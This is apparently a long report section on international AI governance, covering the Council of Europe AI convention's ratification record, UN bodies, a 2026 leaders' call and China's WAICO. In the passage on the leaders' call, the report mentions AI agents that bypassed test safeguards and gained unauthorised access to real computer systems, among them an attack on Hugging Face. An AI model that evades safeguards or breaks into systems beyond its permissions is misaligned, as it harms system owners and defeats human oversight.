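Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, looked for rules on general-purpose AI in places that have no frontier developer, including Britain, Japan, Brazil and the EU. They included only texts that defined general-purpose AI or a subclass of it, or responded to risks specific to it. A provision on loss of control, or on help with making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, was enough on its own.

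The convention did not qualify because it uses the OECD's broad definition of AI, mentions neither of those dangers, and has a risk management article that applies to AI systems in general. Eight jurisdictions in the working paper's sample negotiated or signed the convention, and the paper concludes that none of them gained a duty directed at general-purpose models by doing so. That finding does not cover national laws. The EU and South Korea both have binding, economy-wide rules that require developers to assess risks.

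The Council of Europe convention's general rules can cover a frontier model. A released model that helped terrorists make a nerve agent would threaten the right to life, and Article 16 requires measures that take account of severe harm. A government could cite Article 16 to justify mandatory testing for dangerous capabilities. But a government that required no such tests could also claim to comply, and the convention would require even less of it for models still in the laboratory.

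The drafters knew about the concerns over frontier AI, since the explanatory report lists the Bletchley Declaration among the texts that inspired the negotiations, but they did not include the declaration's warning about catastrophic harm or loss of control. The convention is best understood as a human rights treaty that covers some uses of frontier AI. It could protect the benefits claimant fairly well, but it would do little to stop a company from building a dangerous model.

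### The dispute over general principles

Critics object to both the exemptions and the vague duties. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, has campaigned for ratification but has also urged countries to commit to covering the private sector fully, according to the online encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. Full coverage would remove much of the difference in how the convention treats the agency and the company that sells it the model, although the research exemption would remain.

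Stoyanova argues that the convention fails to fill a gap that its own preparatory study identified. The study found that existing human rights were too general to show how they applied to AI, and proposed making them more concrete. Article 4 only requires AI to be consistent with those rights, which in her view "does not add much". She also finds the explanatory report confusing where it describes this as an obligation to achieve a result. Under human rights law, harm alone does not put a state in breach, because it also matters whether the state knew or should have known of the risk and could reasonably have prevented the harm.

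The drafters say they kept the wording general so that governments could apply the principles flexibly in "a variety of rapidly changing contexts". A rule written for the chatbots of 2023 might already be a poor fit for AI agents that act for hours without supervision, whereas a duty to ensure accountability covers both.

Stoyanova partly agrees with them but rejects the assumption that the AI Act must be stronger than the convention because it sorts systems by risk. Under the Act, a system that helps officials examine asylum claims can fall outside the high-risk category if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or preparatory work, and the meaning of those terms is open to dispute. The convention has no high-risk category, so its general duties still apply to the system. She also thinks its principles could guide the development of human rights standards, which would give them influence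 beyond the convention.

This defence works better for the benefits agency than for the laboratory. Courts and regulators have long experience of judging whether a public decision was fair, and they can use it to give general principles a definite meaning. They have much less experience of deciding when a frontier model is too dangerous to train or release, and the Conference of the Parties can only offer them recommendations. Where the research exemption applies, the principles do not apply at all.

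## The ratification record of the Council of Europe convention

By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the European Union had signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, but only the EU had ratified it. The convention needs four more ratifications to enter into force, including at least three from Council of Europe member states. Until then, signatories' only duty is not to defeat its purpose.

### Signatures and ratifications to October 2026

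The table is based on the Council of Europe convention's page in the Dutch government's treaty database as of 23 October 2026, and adds the stages of adoption and EU approval.

| Date | Step | Signatories so far |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | Committee of Ministers adopts the text | 0 |
| 5 September 2024 | Convention opens for signature. Seven member states sign: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino and the United Kingdom. So do the EU, Israel and the United States | 10 |
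| 5 November 2024 | Montenegro signs | 11 |
| 11 February 2025 | Canada and Japan sign (neither is a member state) | 13 |
| 27 February 2025 | Liechtenstein signs | 14 |
| 27 March 2025 | Switzerland signs | 15 |
| 15 May 2025 | Ukraine signs | 16 |
| 2 September 2025 | Uruguay signs (not a member state) | 17 |
| 9 December 2025 | Bosnia and Herzegovina signs | 18 |
| 27 January 2026 | Armenia signs | 19 |
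| 11 March 2026 | European Parliament consents to EU ratification, by 455 votes to 101 with 74 abstentions | 19 |
| 8 May 2026 | North Macedonia signs | 20 |
| 15 May 2026 | EU ratifies | 20 |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania signs | 21 |

The last two entries match the Council of Europe's announcements that the EU ratified during a ministerial session in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026) and that the total was 21 when Albania signed (Council of Europe, 2026). The voting figures are from European Interest's *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That title is mistaken, because the EU had signed 18 months earlier and Parliament was consenting to ratification.

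Sources differ on when Montenegro signed. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) lists it among the countries that signed on the opening day, but the database dates its signature two months later. The database is probably right, since other accounts of the ceremony report ten signatories and Montenegro would have made eleven.

The database also lags slightly behind events. According to the change log in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, the database's editors have taken between four days and a month to enter each change since early 2025. The October copy could therefore be missing a ratification from the preceding few weeks, though one more would still leave the convention three short.

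### Five ratifications, three of them from member states

The convention enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month waiting period, according to LexBlog, a network of legal blogs. The period starts when five signatories have ratified, including at least three Council of Europe member states.

If Norway, Switzerland, Britain and Japan are the next four to ratify, and the last of them deposits its ratification on 10 March 2027, the three months end on 10 June and the convention enters into force on 1 July 2027. A deposit on any other day in March would lead to the same date of entry into force.

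The EU's ratification counts toward the five required, but not toward the three that must come from Council of Europe member states, because the EU is not a member. At least three of the remaining four must come from the 15 member states that have signed: Albania, Andorra, Armenia, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Iceland, Liechtenstein, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia, Norway, San Marino, Switzerland, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. The fourth can come from another of these or from one of the five other states that have signed.

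This rule gives small European states more say over when the convention takes effect than the leading AI powers have. If the United States, Japan, Canada and Israel all ratified, the convention would have the required five ratifications but still not be in force. If Andorra, Iceland, Liechtenstein and San Marino ratified instead, it would enter into force a few months later, although they together have only about half a million inhabitants and no frontier AI developer. An AI Safety Accord with the same rule could enter into force quickly but cover almost none of the companies it was meant for.

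For now, only the Council of Europe's members, the EU and the eleven non-member states that helped draft the convention can sign it. The Council of Europe can invite other countries to accede only once the convention is in force, as the European Commission explains. Brazil and India therefore cannot join yet.

Article 23 of the convention gives the Conference of the Parties 12 months from entry into force to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus. The first parties have two years from the same date to submit their first reports. If the convention entered into force on 1 July 2027, the EU's first report would be due by 1 July 2029, almost five years after the EU signed.

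The EU is not yet a party as the Vienna Convention defines the term, because the AI convention is not in force. But a list published by the Council of Europe in 2026 puts the EU under the heading "Parties", which could mislead readers into thinking the treaty is already binding.

### Why no EU country has signed separately

All 27 EU countries belong to the Council of Europe, but none has signed the convention, because under EU law only the EU can conclude an international agreement that might "affect common rules or alter their scope". The European Commission notes that this includes agreements in areas that EU law already largely covers. The AI Act covers most of what the convention covers, and EU laws on data protection and discrimination cover more of it. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) therefore concludes that "only the Union should become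 a party".

EU governments sign Council of Europe treaties on subjects they still control. Eucrim's *CoE Ratifications* reports that at least eleven of them, including France, Italy and Poland, signed a convention on the protection of lawyers on 13 and 14 May 2025. Their absence from the AI convention therefore does not indicate that they oppose it.

It was easier for the EU to ratify the convention alone because the convention exempts national security, which is the responsibility of each member state. The Council of the European Union has told the Commission to take no position on national security at the Conference of the Parties. The Council also said that the division of powers between the EU and its member states must be reassessed for any future agreement on AI. If an accord on frontier AI covered work for intelligence agencies, the EU might not be able to ratify it alone, and ratification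 by all 27 member states could take years.

The EU's exclusive role also makes the entry-into-force rule harder to meet, because it leaves only 19 of the Council of Europe's 46 members able to supply the three ratifications. Fifteen of these have signed, but Azerbaijan, Monaco, Serbia and Türkiye have not.

EU countries could still join later if the EU is refused the 27 votes it will request in the Conference, one for each of its members. The Commission is then supposed to propose that the member states accede alongside the EU. But the parties will settle voting rights only after the convention enters into force, so these accessions would come too late to help bring it into force. If every current signatory ratified and the EU's request were granted, the EU would hold 27 of the 47 votes. Britain or Norway might well object, and since the rules require consensus, either could block the request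 if it had ratified by then.

### Counting 21 signatories, 37 countries or the whole G7

Most of the conflicting totals come from different ways of counting the EU. The usual total of 21 includes the EU as one signatory. *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Rotenberg, 2025) gives 37 signatories as of January 2025 because it adds 27 for the EU to the ten states that had signed by then. The same method would now give 47.

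*The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that 16 countries had signed the convention by July 2025, which is correct if the EU counts as a country. It also notes that none of them belonged to the "Global Majority", roughly Africa, Asia and Latin America without the rich states. Uruguay signed in September 2025 and is still the only Latin American signatory, and no African state has signed.

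A Council of Europe leaflet claims "21 signatories including all G7 members". Canada, Japan, Britain and the United States have signed, but France, Germany and Italy have not. The claim about the G7 is true only if the EU's signature also counts as theirs, yet the total of 21 counts the EU as a single signatory. The leaflet also describes the convention as a global framework "in place", which is premature because the treaty is not in force.

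Other reports list the wrong signatories. In November 2024, DataGuidance's *International* (2024) named Canada, Australia, Japan and Mexico among ten signatories, but Canada and Japan did not sign until three months later, and Australia and Mexico have not signed. GZERO Media's *Europe adopts first “binding” treaty on AI* wrongly listed the Vatican as a signatory. All five took part in the negotiations, which probably explains the confusion.

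The European Parliament consented to the convention in March 2026, but the EU did not ratify it until May. AlgeriaTech (2026) wrongly claimed that the "EU Parliament" had ratified it on 11 March and that more than 50 countries had signed, a figure that is too high even if every EU country is counted separately.

### The false report of entry into force in November 2025

The most serious error comes from BABL AI, a company that audits AI systems. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), an article on the company's website, correctly listed the first ten signatories. But an August 2025 update at the top of the article claims that the convention had "crossed the ratification threshold" and would enter into force on 1 November 2025. The update names Britain, France, Norway and Moldova among the countries that had ratified.

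None of them had ratified the convention. More than a year later, the treaty database showed signatures but no ratifications for Britain, Norway and Moldova, and no date of entry into force for any signatory. France had not signed, and EU law prevents it from ratifying alone. The only ratification in the Dutch Treaty Database's change log since March 2025 is the EU's, and the Council of Europe's leaflet also lists only that one. The EU decision of April 2026 still treated entry into force as a future event.

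The claim may have seemed credible because its date is consistent with the rule. A fifth ratification in July 2025 would have led to entry into force on 1 November. Companies that believed it could have wasted money preparing for duties that did not exist, and campaigners could have wrongly concluded that governments no longer needed persuading.

### What ratification has required so far

At the opening ceremony, Marija Pejčinović Burić, then the Council of Europe's Secretary General, said she hoped ratifications would follow quickly, Eunews reported. The EU's member states had approved its signature in August 2024, with 24 delegations voting in favour, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2024). The EU's ratification took just over 20 months from the signing. The Commission took nine months to propose it, Parliament consented nine months later, and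 the final steps took another two months.

The EU needed no new legislation because the AI Act was already in place, so the 20 months it took are a rough measure of how long procedure alone can take a willing signatory. By 23 October 2026, 12 of the 20 states had had at least that long since signing, although Canada and Japan had passed 20 months by only two days.

States without a suitable law have more to do. When North Macedonia signed in May 2026, its next steps were a pre-ratification analysis and aligning national law with the convention, according to Meta.mk's *Македонија ја потпиша Рамковната конвенција на Советот на Европа за вештачка интелигенција*. Ministries, experts and civil society groups were to take part. This work could easily take two years even if no one deliberately delays it.

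### Six governments that have signed but not ratified

Britain, Norway, Switzerland, Japan, Canada and the United States have signed the convention, but none had ratified it by 23 October 2026.

Britain signed the convention more than two years ago. Parliament normally has 21 sitting days to object to ratification, so that step cannot account for most of the delay. Britain has no general AI law comparable to the EU's, so officials first have to establish whether existing laws on data protection, equality and public administration are enough to comply with the convention. The government also decides how much priority to give that work.

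Norway has a clearer route to ratification. It belongs to the European Economic Area, which extends much of the EU's single-market law to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. In June 2025 the Norwegian government began a public consultation on a law to implement the AI Act. Norway has promised to apply the convention's principles to private companies, and such a law would give it a way to do that. It would make sense for the government to finish the law before ratifying.

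The Swiss government announced in February 2025 that it intended to ratify the convention, which it signed six weeks later. It planned to publish draft legal changes for consultation by the end of 2026. Parliament would still have to debate them, so on that timetable Switzerland would not be among the first to ratify.

Japan passed an AI law in May 2025, three months after signing, but the law mainly promotes research and use and relies on companies' voluntary cooperation. This need not prevent ratification, since the convention lets governments address risks from private companies' AI through voluntary measures. Canada signed a month after its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed at the end of Parliament's session, which left the government without the law it had planned for private developers.

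The obstacle to US ratification is political. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), which draws partly on interviews with people involved in the negotiations, finds that the Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on responsible government use of AI, partly because of US rivalry with China. American negotiators argued for general principles that covered only public bodies, since Congress had not decided how to regulate companies. The State Department praised the resulting convention as a baseline in international law. The Trump administration, whose support is needed for ratification, has since rejected global governance of AI.

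American hostility to the convention could discourage other states from joining. Rotenberg, who helped draft it, expected the United States to influence whether non-European states signed and ratified it, as it had with the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime. Canada and Japan signed after President Trump took office, so this hostility has not kept every ally away, but it may give allies less reason to ratify quickly.

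According to Hoxtell, the Commission and many EU countries cared more about wide participation in the convention than about an ambitious text. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, pressed for flexibility, especially on private companies, and the Europeans accepted a less prescriptive text in exchange for wider participation. All four countries signed, but none has ratified, so the EU has not yet secured the participation for which it made the concession.

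### Jimoh's argument that the convention is "expressive hard law"

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer and analyst in Washington, explains the delay less charitably, calling the convention "expressive hard law", according to the Hungarian business news site Portfolio (2026). The convention has the form of hard law, meaning binding rules, but its institutions have not started work, so for now it mainly expresses what governments say they support.

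In this view, governments benefit as soon as they sign. They can claim to support the world's first binding AI treaty and a human-rights approach to regulation, and the treaty's general wording means they do not have to change their laws immediately. Jimoh still gives the signatures some weight, because signatories already have an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose.

Portfolio acknowledges that domestic approval is often harder than signing, but it also gives a political reason for the delay. Once the convention is in force, the Conference of the Parties will begin to interpret it and monitor how governments carry it out. Over time, the Conference could create shared expectations that limit a government's choices on industry or security. Governments may be especially reluctant to accept these limits if competing countries do not take on similar duties at the same pace.

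The record fits the first part of the argument, but it fits ordinary delay almost as well. Eleven of the 20 states signed after the opening day, and none has ratified. Only Norway and Ukraine said how they would deal with private companies when they signed. The other 18 may lawfully wait until they ratify, but their silence suggests many governments signed before deciding how to implement the convention. A government that wanted only the credit for signing would do this, but so would one that planned to work out the details later.

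The EU's ratification shows that a signatory can complete the process, but the EU did not have to change any law to do so. A sceptic could argue that its ratification, too, only expressed support.

The political reason is less convincing. The Conference's recommendations are not binding, and a party that dislikes them can leave. The first parties will write the Conference's rules by consensus, so a government worried about it would have more influence by ratifying early than by staying out. The EU's request for 27 votes is a more concrete reason for caution, since it could give one party a majority.

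A state that cared only about its reputation would also have reason to ratify early. The first member state to ratify would earn more praise than the twenty-second to sign, and its duties would not start until others had ratified too. But it would give up control over when its duties start, which matters to a government whose laws are not ready.

Two years is too short to rule out administrative delay, especially as the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection convention did not enter into force until 1985. The United States is the main exception, but a change of government explains its position better than either theory. Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein will provide a better test. If they put the AI Act into national law and still have not ratified the convention a year or two later, administrative delay will be an unlikely explanation. If all three ratify, they will satisfy the requirement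 for member states, and the convention will need one more ratification to enter into force.

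## The United Nations process and China's AI organisation

Brazil, India and every African country still cannot join the Council of Europe's convention. They can take part in the United Nations' work on AI, which so far consists of non-binding resolutions, a scientific panel and an annual discussion among governments. China has also invited them to join a new body based in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). WAICO's founding agreement is a treaty, but the governments behind it have not described any safety rules for AI developers.

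### The legal weight of General Assembly resolutions

Under the UN Charter, the General Assembly can discuss almost any international subject and make recommendations, but member states do not have to follow them. It has binding authority only over the UN's own affairs, such as the budget and the creation of new UN bodies. The Assembly could therefore set up a scientific panel on AI without waiting for states to ratify a treaty, but it could not require any government or company to give the panel access to a model.

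A resolution can also contribute to customary law. The International Court of Justice said in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons that a resolution can be evidence of a legal rule, depending on its content and the circumstances of its adoption. In its resolutions on AI, the Assembly mostly encourages governments to act and does not declare that the law already requires them to. The resolutions are therefore poor evidence that states believe they have a legal duty to test frontier models, for example.

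The UN Security Council can take decisions that bind every member, but the United States and China could each veto one on AI.

### The American and Chinese resolutions of 2024

The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution devoted to AI on 21 March 2024. The United States proposed it, and more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Its main aim is to promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI that helps countries develop. Governments also called on one another not to use AI systems that cannot operate in line with human rights law, and encouraged measures to identify and reduce risks while a system is being designed and before anyone uses it. The resolution therefore covers the development stage, which the Council of Europe's convention mostly exempts, but its provisions are only recommendations.

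China proposed the second resolution, which the Assembly adopted on 1 July 2024 with more than 140 co-sponsors. It deals with capacity-building, which means helping poorer countries acquire the skills, computing power and data they need to use AI. It also calls for a fair and non-discriminatory business environment, a phrase China could cite against American restrictions on advanced chip sales.

The United States and China each supported the other's resolution, and both passed without a vote. Agreement was easy because neither resolution required either country to change its policy. Both resolutions cover only civilian AI, and the General Assembly deals with autonomous weapons separately.

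### The Global Digital Compact

World leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a wide-ranging plan for international cooperation. The Compact covers internet access, data and online safety as well as AI, and is no more binding than the earlier resolutions. But it politically committed governments to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on how to govern the technology.

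A UN expert advisory group had recommended similar bodies a few days earlier. It had also considered an international AI agency with its own powers but did not recommend one at that stage. Argentina dissociated itself from the Pact but did not force a vote.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

Governments took another 11 months to agree on how the panel and the dialogue would work. The Assembly adopted the terms in a resolution on 26 August 2025, again without a vote.

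The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General proposes them after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two can have the same nationality or work for the same institution. Their task is to assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts and summarise it in an annual report that is relevant to policy but does not prescribe it. They have no authority to test models or demand information from developers.

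The International AI Safety Report, led by Yoshua Bengio, already does similar work to the UN panel. The panel also covers AI's benefits and its effects on society, and it formally presents its findings to governments each year. Its disadvantage is that every government has a say in who sits on it.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, the United States asked for a vote and opposed the appointments. They passed by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. The panel can work without American support, but its findings will probably have less influence in the United States, where most of the leading AI developers are based.

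The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups to exchange experience. The resolution scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The panel was due to present its first report there, less than five months after its members were appointed. A second meeting is to follow in New York in 2027.

Neither body had the power to create duties in 2026. The formal outcome of a dialogue is a summary by its two co-chairs, which governments do not negotiate line by line. After the New York meeting, the co-chairs are to consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities, which will inform a review of the Compact. Even if everything goes to plan, the UN process will produce only an agreed list of subjects in 2027. Governments would still have to decide whether to negotiate rules on any of them.

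### The leaders' call for control of frontier AI

Some governments want to move faster. On 21 September 2026, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. It is a political declaration by the people who endorsed it, and the Assembly has not adopted it. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, it has four main demands:

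- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, test advanced models before release and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
- Governments should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents.
- Countries in every region should have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluators.
- UN members should explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI systems cross defined capability thresholds.

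The proposed institution would revive the idea of common thresholds, which governments dropped after the Seoul summit. Crossing a threshold would lead only to a meeting of governments, which is milder than the promise to stop that companies made in Seoul, but every developer would face the same thresholds. The leaders did not say what the thresholds should be, and they asked UN members only to explore the idea.

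Leaders urged "binding safety measures", according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The description is fair, because they said testing before release should be mandatory. But the call itself is not binding, and a company cannot make testing mandatory for itself. Mandatory testing would require national laws or a treaty.

The leaders justified the call by citing AI systems that had recently bypassed test safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. One example was the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to enikos.gr's *AI*, a Greek report based on Politico's coverage. The leaders did not ask companies to slow down or pause development.

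### Who signed the call and who stayed away

Twenty-two individuals endorsed the call, though reports usually describe them, slightly inaccurately, as 22 countries. One was Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Mesazhi's *Njëzet vende propozojnë një organ mbikëqyrës global* counts 20 countries and the European Union, which would match the 22 endorsers if a second EU official also signed. Most of the others are heads of state or government, including those of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Türkiye's signatory was its foreign minister.

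The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign the call. Nor did India, Japan and South Korea, according to Mesazhi, and DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* adds Italy and Poland. The call therefore lacks the countries that produce nearly all the most capable models. Its signatories include Canada, home to Cohere, and the United Arab Emirates, home to G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute, and von der Leyen's Commission enforces the AI Act on any developer that sells in the EU.

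Stubb personally prefers a body within the UN system like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. He told Politico that the question should stay open so that nobody rejects the idea merely because of its link to the UN, enikos.gr reported. Støre would welcome the G7 taking up the subject, or the G20 under Britain's coming presidency. According to DCNews, he thought these smaller groups were more focused than the UN.

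The IAEA has its own founding treaty, and its inspectors enter nuclear sites under further agreements with each country. The General Assembly could create an AI agency by resolution, but it could not give the agency's inspectors a right to enter a data centre or examine a model. If "verification" in the proposal means more than reading what governments choose to submit, the agency would need a treaty, and that treaty would be an AI Safety Accord in the sense used here.

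UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the call, but the UN dialogue's timetable is too slow to meet the one-year deadline he later proposed for a multilateral framework.

### Support and opposition at the General Assembly

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly that the world needed "a single set of global principles and standards". President Trump and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, rejected any pre-emptive regulation, MercoPress reported. Milei's government had also rejected the Pact for the Future two years earlier. Trump's position matters much more, because an agreement without the United States would leave out OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The following week, Trump signed the voluntary White House accord with six companies, which MercoPress saw as putting the American position into practice.

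The objection to pre-emptive rules has some merit, because governments that regulate before they understand a danger may guard against the wrong one, and international rules are harder to correct than national ones. But AI agents had already broken into other organisations' systems by then, so rules on that danger would no longer be pre-emptive. For the worst dangers, such as AI help with a biological weapon, waiting for the first case could lead to a great many deaths.

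Britain's position is harder to interpret, because Burnham asked for global standards but did not sign a text that called for them. France and Japan did not sign it either. Seven weeks later all three countries signed the Paris declaration on AI safety and security, which covers similar risks but, unlike the September call, does not propose a new institution. Doubts about a new regulator could therefore explain why they did not sign the September call, although a government may also have disliked a text it had no part in writing.

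### The founding agreement of WAICO

China proposed its AI organisation on 26 July 2025, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the founding agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, on the eve of the country's annual AI conference. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the full title as the Agreement on the Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) and describes WAICO as "an independent intergovernmental international organization". It is therefore not part of the UN, although its members say they will follow the purposes of the UN Charter.

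On the first day, 29 countries signed the agreement establishing the World AI Cooperation Organization. Ten were African, 12 were Asian, and the others included Belarus, Brazil, Cuba, Russia, Serbia and Venezuela, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos and Pakistan among the Asian signatories. NEWS.ru's *Россия и Китай вместе с 25 странами создали всемирный альянс по ИИ* adds Algeria, Kyrgyzstan, South Africa and Uzbekistan.

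| Date | Step | Signatories so far |
|---|---|---|
| 26 July 2025 | China proposes the organisation | 0 |
| 16 July 2026 | Agreement signed in Shanghai | 29 |
| 30 and 31 July 2026 | Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam sign | 37 |
| 6 November 2026 | Standing Committee of China's National People's Congress approves ratification | 38 |
| November 2026 | Russian government accepts the agreement | 38 |

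Eight countries signed at the end of July, according to a report carried by Qianlong, a Beijing news site. Another country had joined by 9 November, when a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said there were 38 founding members, according to the business news outlet Yicai.

None of the signatories named in these reports belongs to the G7 or the EU. But Georgia has also signed the Council of Europe's convention, Brazil adheres to the OECD's AI principles, and the presidents of Kazakhstan and South Africa endorsed the leaders' call in September, so the agreement has not divided the world into two camps. A country without frontier developers gives up little by joining several bodies and may get technology or training from each.

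### What WAICO is supposed to do

WAICO's stated aim is to promote cooperation and global governance so that AI is "beneficial, safe and fair", Xinhua reported. When Russia signed, its government named three main functions: making technical standards more consistent, helping AI products from different countries work together, and encouraging open-source development, according to the news agency Interfax. Members will also develop common approaches to governance and safety "exclusively" for civilian AI, according to a summary that Kazakhstan published for public comment, reported by the legal news site Zakon.kz. The comment period ended on 15 July, one day before Kazakhstan signed.

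China emphasises development. Its spokesman said in November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for the Global South, which continues the theme of China's 2024 resolution. Russia's deputy prime minister, Dmitry Grigorenko, also expected membership to help Russian AI products in foreign markets, Interfax reported.

Nobody has described WAICO as having the power to inspect developers, test models or penalise members, and the way Russia joined suggests that it has no such powers. Russian law requires parliament to ratify a treaty on membership of an international organisation if the treaty transfers state powers to the organisation or makes its decisions legally binding on Russia. Russia accepted the WAICO agreement by government resolution, without a vote in parliament, so its lawyers presumably concluded that the agreement does neither.

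The function most relevant to AI safety is the work on technical standards. A common method for testing whether a model can evade human control would be useful even if no member had to apply it. But members could instead spend their time on data formats and translation software, and China's announced priorities suggest this is more likely.

Guterres attended the signing, which gave WAICO some international approval. KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* reports that he called the organisation a "natural development" of an initiative President Xi Jinping had announced in 2023, and said that every nation needed a seat at the table. Sceptics can reply that members may not have equal influence, because China proposed the organisation, hosts it and keeps its treaty records. China's control will depend on how members vote, choose the organisation's head and fund it,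 none of which the announcements covered.

### Approval by China and Russia

China was the first signatory to approve the agreement. In a one-sentence decision on 6 November, the Standing Committee approved the text that the government's representative had signed in July. The State Council can approve lesser agreements itself, so sending this one to the Standing Committee shows that China treats it as a significant legal commitment.

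Russia followed within two weeks. Vesti.ru reported on 18 November that Prime Minister Mikhail Mishustin had signed a resolution accepting the agreement and instructing the foreign ministry to notify China, the depositary. Acceptance has the same legal effect as ratification. No other approvals are known.

It is unclear whether the agreement is in force. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, reported that it enters into force on 26 November 2026, but the same article gives that date for the government's resolution. The date more likely applies to the resolution, because the Russian government can choose when its resolution takes effect, whereas the agreement's date depends on what its terms require of the other signatories. China and Russia did not say in their announcements how many approvals the agreement needs. If it has no rule on this, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties would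 require all the negotiating states to consent, which could take years.

A low threshold is more likely. The agreement that founded another Chinese-led body, the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, entered into force in August 2025, just under three months after the signing ceremony. In early November 2026, however, WAICO was still preparing for full operations, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). The term "founding members" calls for some caution because most of the 38 countries have only signed, like the 20 states that have signed the Council of Europe's convention without ratifying it.

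### Whether the Council of Europe's convention is the only AI treaty

The Council of Europe calls its convention the first legally binding international treaty on AI. That is still defensible if it refers to treaties wholly about AI, because the convention opened for signature 22 months before the ceremony in Shanghai, but it is no longer the only such treaty.

WAICO's founding agreement fits the Vienna Convention's definition of a treaty. It is a written agreement between states, it creates an organisation under international law, and it has a depositary. Stan (2026) also describes it as a treaty in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*. Some older treaties on other subjects also contain provisions on AI. In the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement of 2020, for example, Chile, New Zealand and Singapore agreed to try to promote ethical frameworks for AI.

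Of the two treaties devoted to AI, only the Council of Europe's convention appears to require governments to regulate the use of AI. Parties to WAICO's agreement, as far as their governments have explained it, only have to take part in an organisation.

This difference also affects how quickly each can enter into force. Governments may have to change their laws before they ratify the convention, but joining an organisation seldom requires new legislation. If WAICO begins work before the convention takes effect, that will not show that governments prefer its approach to AI safety, because joining it commits them to much less.

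### The UN and WAICO compared

| | UN resolutions, panel and dialogue | Leaders' call, September 2026 | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth | All 193 UN members | About 20 countries and the EU | 38 signatories |
| Legal form | Recommendations, which also created two UN bodies | Political declaration | Treaty founding an organisation; entry into force unconfirmed |
| Major powers | The United States voted against the panel's members | The United States, China, Britain, France, India and Japan did not sign | China and Russia have approved it; no G7 signatory reported |
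| Authority over frontier developers | None | None, but it proposes an institution to enable verification | None reported |

The UN's advantage is that it is the only forum here in which the United States, China and the countries without frontier developers all have a seat. Both powers supported its 2024 resolutions. But a body open to everyone tends to agree on what its least willing members will accept, and the American vote against the panel shows that even a group of scientists with no authority over anyone can now be more than those members will accept.

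WAICO has a stronger legal form than the UN process, but this matters little while its members have no specific duties. Its greatest weakness as a basis for an accord is that the United States is not a member and would be unlikely to join an organisation that China founded and hosts. The US and Chinese governments agreed after a summit in September 2026 to discuss AI directly, which reduces their need for either forum.

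The gap is clearest in verification. Only the leaders have called for an institution that could check what governments and developers do, and their call lacks the support of both countries whose developers matter most. WAICO could still do useful preparatory work if its members agreed on methods for testing dangerous capabilities. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science is already working on such methods without China. Unless the two groups cooperate, negotiators of a future accord could face two rival sets of tests, and each power would have reason to insist on its own.

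## Understandings between the United States and China

The United States and China have no bilateral treaty on AI. Their officials held one round of talks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments set up a regular dialogue and promised to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other, but it was not yet working in mid-November. The US Treasury secretary has also described an understanding on military AI reached at a summit in Shenzhen, but neither government has put it in writing.

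### The Geneva talks of May 2024

President Biden and President Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 that their governments should hold formal talks on AI. Officials met in Geneva six months later. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the delegations were poorly matched because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials.

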